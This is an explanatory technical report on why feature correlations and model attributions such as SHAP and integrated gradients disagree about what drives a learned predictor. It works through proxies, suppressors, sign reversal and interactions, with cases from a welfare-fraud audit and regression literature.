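# Why feature correlations and model attributions disagree about what drives a learned predictor, and when to trust each

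## Correlation, attribution and the predictor they describe

A learned predictor is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes a row of input features, such as a person's age, income and district, and returns a prediction, such as a price, a probability or a risk score. Large predictors combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can work out by inspecting the function, so the people who build and audit them ask which features drive the output. One common approach is to correlate each feature, taken alone, with the predictions. Another is to use an attribution method, which uses the model itself to divide an output among the features. The two approaches can rank the same features in opposite orders.

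An audit of a Dutch welfare model illustrates this disagreement. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a predictor that turned 315 features of a welfare recipient into a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1, and officials referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model file and tested its features in two ways, described in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. They first compared groups as they occur in the data. Parents scored above the high-risk threshold almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, while women's average score exceeded men's by only 0.01. They then copied the dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone while keeping the rest fixed, and scored each copy. Over-representation was only 1.09 when everyone was made a parent of one child and 1.13 when everyone was made a woman, and the gap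 in average scores between the sexes grew to almost 0.02.

Age mattered more than either parenthood or gender. An auditor would have ranked parenthood above gender based on the group comparison, but gender narrowly above parenthood based on the switching test. Both results are correct. Braun and colleagues conclude that parents score high partly because of parenthood itself and partly because of features that accompany it, such as having been in a relationship. For women, the accompanying features work against the effect of gender and hide some of it.

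"Drives" causes confusion because it covers at least three different claims. A feature may be associated with the prediction, so that cases with high values of it tend to receive high outputs. The model may use the feature in its computation, so that changing this one input changes the output. Or the feature may affect the target, the real quantity being predicted, so that altering the feature in the world would alter the outcome. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) gives a similar list of what "important" can mean, but instead of association it includes a loss of accuracy when the model lacks the feature.

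A model can rely heavily on a feature that has no effect on the target. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated subscription customers, so that they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. SHAP, an attribution method, ranked discounts, advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer reported as the top three drivers. In the simulation, advertising and bug reports have no effect on renewals. The model uses bug reports because customers who need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, and it uses advertising spend because it summarises several real causes. Discounts slightly increase renewals in the simulation, but the model associates them with fewer renewals because the sales force gives them to customers who are likely to leave. The attributions describe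 the model accurately, but a manager who used them to set the advertising budget would waste money.

### Correlation with the predictions

Write $X_j$ for a feature and $f(X)$ for the prediction. The Pearson correlation between them is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X))}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_{f(X)}}$$

The correlation $r_j$ runs from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the direction of the relationship. People who rank features by correlation usually sort them by absolute value. The formula holds no other feature fixed, so $r_j$ is a marginal correlation. Anything that tends to accompany $X_j$ in the data also contributes to it.

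For a yes/no feature, the formula reduces to something close to Rotterdam's group comparison. If a share $p$ of cases have the feature, $r_j$ equals the gap between the two groups' average predictions, multiplied by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and divided by the standard deviation of the predictions. A rare feature therefore gets a smaller correlation for the same gap, about five times smaller when 1% of cases have the feature than when half do.

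Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between a feature and the prediction. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it measures how consistently the prediction rises with the feature, whether along a line or a curve. If $X$ follows a standard normal distribution and the model outputs $X^3$, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.77. If the model outputs $X^2$, both are zero, even though the output depends only on $X$.

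Some studies correlate each feature with the model's predictions, while others, including many medical papers, correlate it with the actual outcome. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) trains a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and computes both SHAP values and each feature's correlation with the model's scores. *Risk stratification for CMV reactivation in sepsis patients* reports that its SHAP ranking differs somewhat from the ranking by single-variable odds ratios, but those ratios relate each variable to the patients' actual outcomes. Part of that difference may come from the model's errors, so it is weaker evidence that the two measures conflict than a disagreement with correlations computed on the predictions would be.

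### The Shapley value

Most attribution methods in wide use build on an idea that Lloyd Shapley published in the early 1950s for sharing a group's gains among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when they join, taken over every group of colleagues who might already be at work.

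In a model the features take the place of the employees. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. Feature $i$ then has the Shapley value

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the average contribution of $i$ over all orderings.

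With two features the arithmetic fits on a few lines. Suppose a model predicts a delivery time in minutes from rain ($x_1$) and rush hour ($x_2$), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 20 + 4x_1 + 6x_2 + 8x_1x_2$$

The last term is an interaction, so rain adds 4 minutes outside rush hour and 12 during it. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. If we know neither condition, the best summary of the output is its average over the four cases, 27. For a delivery in the rain at rush hour, the prediction is 38. If we know only that it is raining, we average 24 and 38 to get 31. If we know only that it is rush hour, we average 26 and 38 to get 32.

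If rain comes first, it contributes 31 − 27 = 4 minutes. If it comes second, it contributes 38 − 32 = 6. Its Shapley value is the average, 5. Rush hour contributes 32 − 27 = 5 minutes if it comes first and 38 − 31 = 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6. The two values add up to the 11-minute difference between the average prediction and this one. The same steps give the values for the other three cases.

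| Rain | Rush hour | Prediction | Shapley value of rain | Shapley value of rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | −3 | −4 |
| Yes | No | 24 | +3 | −6 |
| No | Yes | 26 | −5 | +4 |
| Yes | Yes | 38 | +5 | +6 |

One step in this calculation involved a choice. A fitted model needs a full row of inputs and has no output for "rain, rush hour unknown", so somebody has to supply a rule that assigns one. That rule is the value function, and there are two main choices. Interventional Shapley values draw the unknown features independently of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values draw them from their distribution given the known ones. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the unknown features:

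$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the interventional and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent. The features in the delivery example are independent, so the numbers above hold under either rule. If rain and rush hour tended to coincide, the rules would give different values. (Chen and colleagues call the interventional kind "marginal", a term unrelated to marginal correlation.) *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) compares interventional values with a version for decision trees that approximates the conditional kind, and describes the difference as roughly that between being true to the model and being true to the data.

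### SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance

SHAP is the best-known application of Shapley values to predictors. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined it with the conditional value function, then assumed independent features to simplify the computation, which turns the conditional value function into the interventional one. The name SHAP has since been used for both versions. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, the independence assumption gives feature $j$ an attribution of $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, its weight times its distance from the average. For most other models, exact calculation directly from the formula is infeasible because 315 features have more than $10^{94}$ subsets. Software therefore samples subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

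Integrated gradients suits models with derivatives, such as neural networks. The user picks a reference input $x'$, and the method adds up the model's slope in each feature along the straight line from $x'$ to the case in question:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The results sum to the difference between the two outputs, a property that Sarpong and Commey list as completeness. The method attributes 8 minutes to rain and 10 to rush hour when applied to the delivery formula, with a dry delivery outside rush hour as the reference. These values are larger than the earlier Shapley values of 5 and 6 because they add up to the 18-minute difference from the reference, while the Shapley values add up to the 11-minute difference from the average.

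Permutation importance scores a feature over the whole dataset directly. It shuffles that feature's values across the cases, reruns the model and records how much the error rises. If the delivery model were perfectly accurate, shuffling rain would raise its mean squared error from 0 to 40, and shuffling rush hour would raise it from 0 to 58. Unlike SHAP and integrated gradients, this method needs the true target values.

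SHAP values and correlations can conflict in a routine analysis. *A dual-branch CNN-LSTM framework for exploratory classification of colorectal cancer histopathology* has a second branch that predicts liver cancer from clinical records. The paper notes that hepatitis B status, hepatitis C status and alcohol consumption have high SHAP values in this branch but low linear correlations. It suggests that this is because a correlation covers one pair of variables at a time, whereas SHAP reflects how a nonlinear model uses features in combination. This explanation is possible, but the paper does not test it.

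### From single predictions to a ranking

A Shapley value applies to one feature in one case. To rank features for a whole model, analysts usually average each feature's absolute Shapley values over many cases. In the delivery example, this gives 5 minutes for rush hour and 4 for rain. Others use the standard deviation, which here is about 5.1 minutes for rush hour and 4.1 for rain.

The two summaries agree in this example but can disagree when a feature is rare. Suppose a linear model has two independent yes/no features, one with a weight of 10 that is present in 1% of cases and the other with a weight of 1 that is present in half. The common feature ranks first by mean absolute value (0.5 versus 0.2), but the rare one ranks first by standard deviation (1.0 versus 0.5). Two analysts who computed identical attributions could therefore publish different rankings because they chose different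 summaries.

Both summaries discard the sign. An average of 5 minutes for rush hour doesn't show whether rush hour lengthens or shortens deliveries. Some authors keep the sign by plotting every case. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) ranks features by mean absolute Shapley value but also plots a dot for each respondent, placed by the signed value and coloured by the respondent's value on the feature.

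A single global score also hides context. Rain adds 5 minutes to the prediction in rush hour and 3 outside it, so the single figure of 4 matches neither. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, warn that a global score can rank a feature with a strong effect in one region of the input space below a feature with a weak effect everywhere. Combining scores across a model's outputs can also hide information. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) studied predictors of the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion, and traced the importance of the variable y largely to its influence on one output, z. The aggregated scores had obscured this.

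A high average attribution also does not mean that a feature makes the model more accurate. A feature can have sizeable attributions because the model has fitted noise in it. Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *qshap* that averages of absolute SHAP values do not break down a model's goodness of fit, and they offer a separate Shapley calculation to do so.

### What each method needs from the model

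Computing a marginal correlation requires only a record of inputs and outputs. Attribution methods generally need the model itself, because they run it on altered inputs, such as rows with one feature switched, rows with several features redrawn, or points along a line from a reference input. Braun and colleagues spent nearly two years obtaining the materials for their experiment. Without the model file, they could only have compared groups, because switching a person's gender in the input requires rerunning the model.

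*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) objects that the most popular importance methods alter inputs by mixing values from different observations, and so produce rows that are unlikely, physically impossible or even contradictory. The Rotterdam team faced this problem when they found more than 130 dependencies among the variables, such as the one between being a parent and the number of children. They changed dependent variables together, but acknowledge that some of their hypothetical people may still be over 60 with a young child. Mase and colleagues propose Cohort Shapley, which compares the case being explained with similar observed cases and never invents a row. It can assign importance to a feature that the model does not take as an input.

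Auditors often have no access to the model. COMPAS, for example, is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) replicated an earlier finding that a model that includes race predicts COMPAS scores well. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in that dataset, and the paper argues that the score depends on race at most weakly after accounting for those two. This was only a hypothesis, because the researchers could not change a defendant's record and rerun the score.

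## How the two measures come to disagree

Features in real data are correlated with each other, as race, age and criminal history are in the COMPAS records. A feature's marginal correlation includes the effects of the features it is correlated with, which its interventional Shapley value leaves out. In a linear model, a single equation describes this difference and accounts for unused proxies, suppressors and reversed signs. Interactions and U-shaped effects need a second step because they make the model's slope vary from case to case.

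### The covariance identity

Let the model be $f(X) = b + \sum_k w_k X_k$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. Its entry $\Sigma_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$, and its diagonal entry $\Sigma_{jj}$ is the variance $\sigma_j^2$. A feature's covariance with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the terms, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X)) = (\Sigma w)_j = w_j\sigma_j^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} \Sigma_{jk}\, w_k$$

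The first term on the right depends on the feature's own weight. The others depend on the weights of other features and can be large even when $w_j$ is zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) discusses the vector $\Sigma w$ as an importance score called the "activation pattern".

The Shapley value of the same feature takes two steps. When only the features in $S$ are known, the interventional value function replaces every other feature by its average $\mu_k$:

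$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = b + \sum_{k \in S} w_k x_k + \sum_{k \notin S} w_k \mu_k$$

When feature $j$ joins $S$, one term changes from $w_j\mu_j$ to $w_j x_j$ and everything else stays put. The contribution is therefore the same in every ordering, and so is the average:

$$\phi_j = w_j (x_j - \mu_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee had to assume independent features to derive this formula. But under the interventional rule, it holds for any $\Sigma$ and contains no entry of $\Sigma$.

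To compare rankings, we need both measures on one scale. The attributions of feature $j$ have standard deviation $|w_j|\sigma_j$. Write $a_j = w_j\sigma_j$ for the version that keeps its sign, $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between two features and $\sigma_f$ for the standard deviation of the predictions. Dividing the covariance identity by $\sigma_j$ gives

$$\sigma_f\, r_j = a_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \rho_{jk}\, a_k$$

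In a linear model, then, a feature's marginal correlation equals, up to a factor common to all features, the spread of its own attributions plus the spread of every other feature's attributions, each weighted by that feature's correlation with the first. All disagreement between the two measures comes from the second part, the shared term.

Statisticians used both quantities in regression long before people talked about explaining models. In *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012) call the correlation of a feature with the fitted predictions its structure coefficient, and compare it with the beta weight, which is $a_j$ divided by the standard deviation of the target. They report as an advantage that associations between features do not affect structure coefficients. This is true only in the narrow sense that the formula for $r_j$ contains no other feature.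 The predictions still depend on the other features, so with the weights held fixed, any change in $\rho_{jk}$ changes $r_j$.

### Correlation with the predictions and with the target

For a good enough model, it makes no difference to the ranking whether an analyst correlates features with the predictions or with the real outcomes. The ideal predictor under squared error is the average of the target given all the features, $f(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of a feature with the target into two parts:

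$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(X_j,\, E[Y \mid X]\bigr) + E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

Once all the features are fixed, $X_j$ cannot vary, so the last term is zero. This leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X))$. The two correlations still differ in size because the target varies more than the predictions do, but the factor $\sigma_f/\sigma_Y$ is the same for every feature, so both correlations rank the features in the same order. A least-squares linear regression has the same property on its own training data, even when it is far from ideal. Nathans and colleagues express this property as a formula in which the structure coefficient equals the feature's correlation with the target divided by $R$, the correlation between target and predictions.

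This limits what a marginal correlation can reveal about a model. If the model is close to ideal, its correlations are close to those already in the data, so any other accurate model would produce nearly the same ones.

### Four features with known answers

A small linear model is enough to turn one ranking almost upside down. Take four independent quantities with mean zero: a signal $S$ with variance 1, a disturbance $D$ with variance 4, a second useful quantity $X_3$ with variance 1, and measurement noise $E$ with variance 0.25. The model receives $X_3$ and three mixtures of the rest. $X_1 = S + D$ is the signal buried in the disturbance, $X_2 = D$ is the disturbance alone, and $X_4 = S + E$ is a slightly noisy reading of the signal. The target is $S + 0.5X_3$, which a model can compute exactly as

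$$Y = f(X) = X_1 - X_2 + 0.5\,X_3$$

The predictions have variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$.

| Feature | Made of | Weight | Correlation with $f$ | Standard deviation of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $S + D$ | 1 | 0.40 | 2.24 |
| $X_2$ | $D$ | −1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| $X_3$ | itself | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| $X_4$ | $S + E$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Correlation ranks the features $X_4$, $X_3$, $X_1$, $X_2$, while attribution ranks them $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$, $X_4$. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8, where −1 would be a complete reversal. These figures contain no estimation error, and the model's predictions are perfect.

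$X_4$ is a proxy that the model doesn't use. It has the highest correlation with the predictions but zero attribution. Its own term in the identity is zero, so its entire correlation comes from the shared term. It correlates at 0.40 with $X_1$, whose attributions have a spread of 2.24, which gives $0.40 \times 2.24 / 1.12 = 0.80$. The model ignores $X_4$ because $X_1 - X_2$ recovers the signal exactly, whereas $X_4$ contains noise. Replacing the $X_4$ column with random numbers would not change any prediction. Yet $X_4$ alone accounts for 64% of the variance of the predictions, compared with 20% for $X_3$ and 16% for $X_1$.

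The difference would be starker without the noise $E$. $X_4$ would then equal $S$, and a second model, $X_4 + 0.5X_3$, would return the same number as the first in every case. Both models would have the same correlations, with $X_4$ highest at 0.89, but their attributions would match only for $X_3$: the spreads would be 2.24, 2.00, 0.50 and 0 for the first model, and 0, 0, 0.50 and 1 for the second. Correlations depend on a model only through its outputs on the data, so they are the same for any two models whose outputs agree there.

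**The suppressor**, $X_2$, is the opposite case, with a large attribution and no correlation with the target. In the covariance identity, its own term is $-1 \times 4 = -4$, which is cancelled by a shared term of $+4$ that arises because $X_1$ and $X_2$ contain the same disturbance. $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting the target, but adding it to $X_1$ raises the share of the target's variance explained by the best linear prediction from 16% to 80%.

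The large attributions to $X_1$ and $X_2$ mostly cancel. For example, let $S = 1$, $D = 3$ and $X_3 = 0$. Then $X_1 = 4$ receives +4 and $X_2 = 3$ receives −3, so the prediction is 1. Across the data, the two attributions have variances of 5 and 4 and a correlation of −0.89, so their sum has a variance of only 1. Ranking features by the average size of their attributions ignores this cancellation.

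If a suppressor cancels noise in just one other feature, the spread of its attributions never exceeds that feature's. Setting the suppressor's correlation to zero in the identity gives $|a_2| = |\rho_{12}|\,|a_1|$, which in the example is $0.89 \times 2.24 = 2.00$. The suppressor's raw weight has no such limit. Wilming and colleagues point out that in a similar two-feature problem, it can be more than twice the weight of the only informative feature. This happens when the suppressor's values vary little compared with the noise it cancels.

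Nathans and colleagues use disagreement between the two measures as a diagnostic. A near-zero structure coefficient with a substantial beta weight, as for $X_2$, points to a suppressor. A large structure coefficient with a small beta weight, as for $X_4$, means that the feature shares variance with another feature and the regression has assigned that variance to the other. The comparison does not identify the other feature involved, so they recommend commonality analysis, which divides the explained variance among all subsets of the features.

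### Where the word "suppressor" comes from

The term comes from psychometric work on selection tests. Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, credit Paul Horst, who noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the criterion could still improve prediction of the criterion through its correlation with other predictors. The economist Horst Mendershausen had described such variables two years earlier as "clearing variates", according to Pandey and Elliott (2010), in *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research*. Paul Horst divided predictors into prediction variables and suppression variables, and expected the first to receive positive weights and the second negative ones, as $X_1$ and $X_2$ do.

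The standard example is pilot selection in the Second World War. A written test of technical ability also measures how well a candidate reads. Verbal skill is uncorrelated with flying skill, but adding a verbal test to the equation improves the forecast because it removes the reading component from the technical score. VVSOR (2020), the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, attributes this example to Horst's 1941 work, which seems early for results from wartime selection.

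Later writers widened the term. In 1957 Ardie Lubin added the negative suppressor, which correlates positively with the outcome but receives a negative weight. In 1974 Anthony Conger redefined suppressors by their effect on other predictors, so that a variable is a suppressor for any feature whose regression weight increases when the variable is added to the model. He also described reciprocal suppression, in which two features each correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, so that each has a larger weight beside the other than alone. Pandey and Elliott report an example from research on aggression among more than 4,000 students, in which shame had a weight of 0.10 alone and 0.21 once guilt was in the model. Shame and guilt correlate positively with each other but are related to aggression in opposite directions, so reversing the guilt scale gives the pattern Conger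 described.

Conger's definition includes features that Horst's excludes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that existing definitions partly contradict one another or make sense only for linear models. They adopt a causal definition that allows a suppressor to be informative about the target by itself. Kim (2019) also takes a causal view, but of suppressors in Horst's original sense, and finds that they arise from the same causal structures as instrumental variables, which economists use to isolate the effect of one variable on another. From here on, this report uses "suppressor" in Horst's narrow sense.

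Correlations of exactly zero are rare outside constructed examples, but near-zero correlations occur. Pandey and Elliott describe a study of administrators' salaries at American educational institutions in which level of education correlated at only 0.014 with pay at private institutions. Yet its regression coefficient was significant and negative, and adding it raised the explained variance from 22% to 36%. By the formula for structure coefficients, its correlation with that model's predictions would be about 0.02. Screening variables one at a time would have dropped it first. Gender in the Rotterdam audit is a milder case of the same pattern.

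### Sign reversal

A correlation and an attribution can also disagree about direction. Take

$$f(X) = X_1 - 0.5\,X_2$$

with both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the features. Raising $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed always lowers the output. In the data, though, $X_2$ seldom rises without $X_1$. Its covariance with the prediction is $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.3$, and dividing by $\sigma_f = \sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$ gives a correlation of +0.45. On a SHAP plot that colours each dot by the feature's value, the high values of $X_2$ would all lie on the negative side, while a scatter plot of $X_2$ against the predictions would slope upwards.

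The sign flips when the shared term is opposite in sign to the feature's own term and larger in magnitude. Here, that happens for any weight on $X_2$ between 0 and −0.8. At exactly −0.8, the correlation is zero and $X_2$ is a suppressor in Horst's sense. Below −0.8, the correlation is negative, like the weight. Conger's definition of a suppressor applies on both sides of −0.8, because including $X_2$ raises the best weight for $X_1$, in the example from 0.6 to 1.

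The two measures can differ in sign even when the correlations are moderate. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* gives an example in which two features correlate at 0.40 and 0.20 with an outcome and at 0.60 with each other. The regression weights are 0.44 and −0.06. The second feature would correlate at about +0.50 with the model's predictions, even though its weight is slightly negative.

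John Pratt proposed multiplying the two measures in 1987, which is one way to try to settle such conflicts. Nathans and colleagues describe the result as the product measure. The products sum to the variance of the predictions, $\sum_j w_j(\Sigma w)_j$, so each product can be read as a feature's share of that variance. In the four-feature example, the shares are 80% for $X_1$, 20% for $X_3$ and zero for the proxy and the suppressor, which looks sensible. In the sign-reversal example, they are 133% for $X_1$ and −33% for $X_2$. Nathans and colleagues advise against the measure when large negative values appear, because a negative share of variance has no useful meaning.

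### From weights to average slopes

A nonlinear model has no fixed weights, but if the features follow a normal distribution, the covariance identity survives with one change. For a normal density $p$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, differentiation gives $(x - \mu)\,p(x) = -\Sigma\,\nabla p(x)$. Multiply both sides by $f(x)$ and integrate. The left side becomes the list of covariances between the features and the predictions. On the right, integration by parts moves the derivative from $p$ to $f$ and removes the minus sign, because $p$ vanishes at infinity. The result is Stein's lemma:

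$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, f(X)) = \sum_k \Sigma_{jk}\; E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right]$$

The average slope of the model in feature $k$ replaces the weight $w_k$. *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) states a version with mild conditions: the function must have a derivative almost everywhere, and its average absolute slopes must be finite. In that version, $X_j$ can also be a variable outside the model, provided it is jointly normal with the inputs, so the result covers proxies that the model doesn't use, whether the model is linear or a neural network.

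We can check this with the cubic model from the first section. If $X$ is standard normal and $f(X) = X^3$, the average slope is $E[3X^2] = 3$. The predictions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, so the Pearson correlation is $3/3.87 \approx 0.77$, which matches the value in the first section.

The lemma assumes normality, so for skewed features it is at best a guide. For example, if $X$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the model outputs $X^2$, the true covariance is 4, but variance times average slope is 2.

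Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023), in *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, use the lemma to estimate slopes of simulators that take a lot of computation and supply no derivatives. They emphasise that a regression on simulated runs recovers the average gradient, not the gradient at any one point. They also mention an argument that the covariances alone keep the essential quality of a gradient, because their signs show which coordinate directions lead uphill. The sign-reversal example contradicts this for single coordinates, since its second feature has a covariance of 0.3 but a weight of −0.5. In a linear model, though, moving all the features together in proportion to $\Sigma w$ does raise the output, because the rise is proportional to the variance of the predictions.

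Stein's lemma thus shows a second source of disagreement besides the shared term. Slopes of opposite sign cancel in the average, so a model can respond strongly to a feature in every case and still have zero covariance with it. Attributions do not cancel because analysts summarise them using absolute values or the standard deviation.

### Interactions

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $f(X) = X_1X_2$. The output is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. Neither feature alone helps predict the output, so each has zero correlation with it.

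The output averages zero when neither feature is known and when only one is. In the Shapley calculation, the first feature added therefore contributes nothing, and the second contributes the whole output $x_1x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of $x_1x_2/2$, which is +0.5 or −0.5, so each has a mean absolute attribution of 0.5. The result is the same under either value function.

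Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, write the Shapley value in a form that shows which contributions the correlation leaves out. They group a feature's contributions by how many other features are already known, average within each group, and then average the $d$ group results with equal weight. The group with no other feature known contains a single contribution, which is $E[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j] - E[f(X)]$ under the conditional rule. The covariance of $X_j$ with the predictions depends on the model only through this term. In the product example the term is zero, so the whole attribution comes from the group with one other feature known. Kwon and Zou argue against equal weights because they consider some groups more informative than others.

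The coding of the features decides whether the correlations vanish. Martin and Haufe use the product of two independent features coded 0 and 1 to argue that single-feature measures are insufficient, and state that each feature has zero importance by itself. With that coding it does not. The product averages 1/4 overall and $X_1/2$ once $X_1$ is known, so the single-feature term is $X_1/2 - 1/4$, and each feature correlates at 0.58 with the output. The reason is that a 0/1 product contains separate effects of both features. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the same features recoded as ±1, then

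$$X_1X_2 = \tfrac14\,(1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2)$$

Only the last term is a pure interaction. Martin and Haufe's wider point stands, but it needs the ±1 version.

In practice, most features that interact also have separate effects, and then the two measures disagree less or not at all. In the delivery model of the first section, rain always lengthens the predicted time. Rush hour correlates with the predicted time at 0.75 and rain at 0.60, so the correlations rank the two features in the same order as the attributions do. An interaction brings a feature's correlation to zero only when the feature raises the prediction in some cases, lowers it in others, and these effects balance.

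### U-shaped effects

The same cancellation can happen within a single feature. In the first section's example of $f(X) = X^2$ with $X$ standard normal, the correlation is zero because the slope $2X$ averages to zero. Because the model has only one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus its average, $x^2 - 1$, which has a mean absolute value of about 0.97.

A zero correlation like this depends on where the data lie. If the mean of $X$ moves from 0 to 1 and the model stays the same, the correlation becomes $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$, because most cases now lie where the output rises with $X$. Suppose a hospital's risk model gives high scores to both very low and very high blood pressure. Blood pressure might then have almost no correlation with the risk score in one ward and a strong correlation in another.

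### What other measures of association would catch

Pearson correlation has several substitutes. Spearman's rank correlation handles curved relationships that only rise or only fall. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and distance correlation compares the distances between pairs of cases on one variable with their distances on the other. Both are zero only when the variables are independent, so they respond to dependence of any shape. But all three measures still take one feature at a time, which limits how much they can improve on Pearson correlation.

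| Mechanism | Rank correlation | Mutual information or distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unused proxy | Still high | Still high |
| Suppressor in the four-feature example | Still zero | Still zero |
| Sign reversal | Still positive | High, but without a sign |
| Product of two ±1 features | Still zero | Still zero for each feature alone |
| U-shape centred on the data | Still zero | Detected |

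A more sensitive measure of association resolves the disagreement only for the U-shaped relationship. It still misses the suppressor $X_2$, because $X_2$ consists of $D$ and the predictions consist of $S$ and $X_3$, which are independent of $D$. It still rates the proxy highly, because the proxy's association with the predictions is real.

For the ±1 product, an analyst would have to test features jointly, because the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ carries one full bit of information about the output and each feature alone carries none. A model with 315 features has 49,455 pairs to test, and testing them all would still miss a product of three ±1 features. The product of two independent standard normal features is easier to detect. Its correlation with each feature is also zero, but its values spread more widely when either feature is far from zero, and both mutual information and distance correlation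 detect that change.

### When the two rankings must agree

If the model is linear and the features are uncorrelated, the shared term vanishes and $\sigma_f r_j = a_j$. Each correlation is then the standard deviation of that feature's attribution, up to a sign and a common scale, so the rankings coincide. Nathans and colleagues give the regression version, in which beta weights equal correlations when predictors are uncorrelated. Other summaries of the attributions can rank the features differently. In the first section's example of a rare and a common feature, where the two summaries disagree, correlation and the standard deviation both rank the rare feature first.

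Curvature weakens the guarantee even without correlated inputs. Suppose the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(X) = \sum_k g_k(X_k)$, and the features are independent. The attribution of feature $j$ is then $g_j(x_j)$ minus its average, and

$$\sigma_f\, |r_j| = \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}(X_j, g_j(X_j))\bigr| \times \mathrm{SD}(g_j(X_j))$$

A feature's correlation is proportional to the spread of its attributions multiplied by a factor for how straight its function is. This factor is 1 for a line, 0.77 for the cubic and 0 for the centred U-shape. If all the functions are equally straight, the two measures must rank the features the same way, but the rankings can differ even when every function is increasing. For example, with $f(X) = 0.31X_1^3 + X_2$ and independent standard normal inputs, the attributions of $X_1$ have a larger standard deviation than those of $X_2$ (1.20 against 1), but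 $X_1$ has the smaller correlation, in the ratio 0.93 to 1.

Correlated inputs do not always disturb the order in a linear model. With two features they cannot disturb it at all, since the identity gives

$$\sigma_f^2\,(r_1^2 - r_2^2) = (1 - \rho_{12}^2)(a_1^2 - a_2^2)$$

and the two differences always have the same sign. A second feature can reverse the direction of the first or reduce its correlation to zero, but in a linear model it takes a third to change the ranking. The order is also safe with any number of features if every pair has the same non-negative correlation, short of 1, and all the weights are positive, because the shared term then amounts to adding the same constant to every feature after a common rescaling.

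In other linear models, an analyst can check each pair of features separately. Let $B_j = \sum_{k\neq j}|\rho_{jk}\,a_k|$ be the largest possible size of feature $j$'s shared term. If $|a_j|$ exceeds $|a_i|$ by more than $B_i + B_j$, feature $j$ must rank above feature $i$ on both measures. The test is conservative, and few pairs pass it in wide datasets. With 50 features whose attributions all have a spread of 1, pairwise correlations of just 0.1 allow a shared term of up to 4.9, almost five times the feature's own spread.

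## The case for requiring a statistical association

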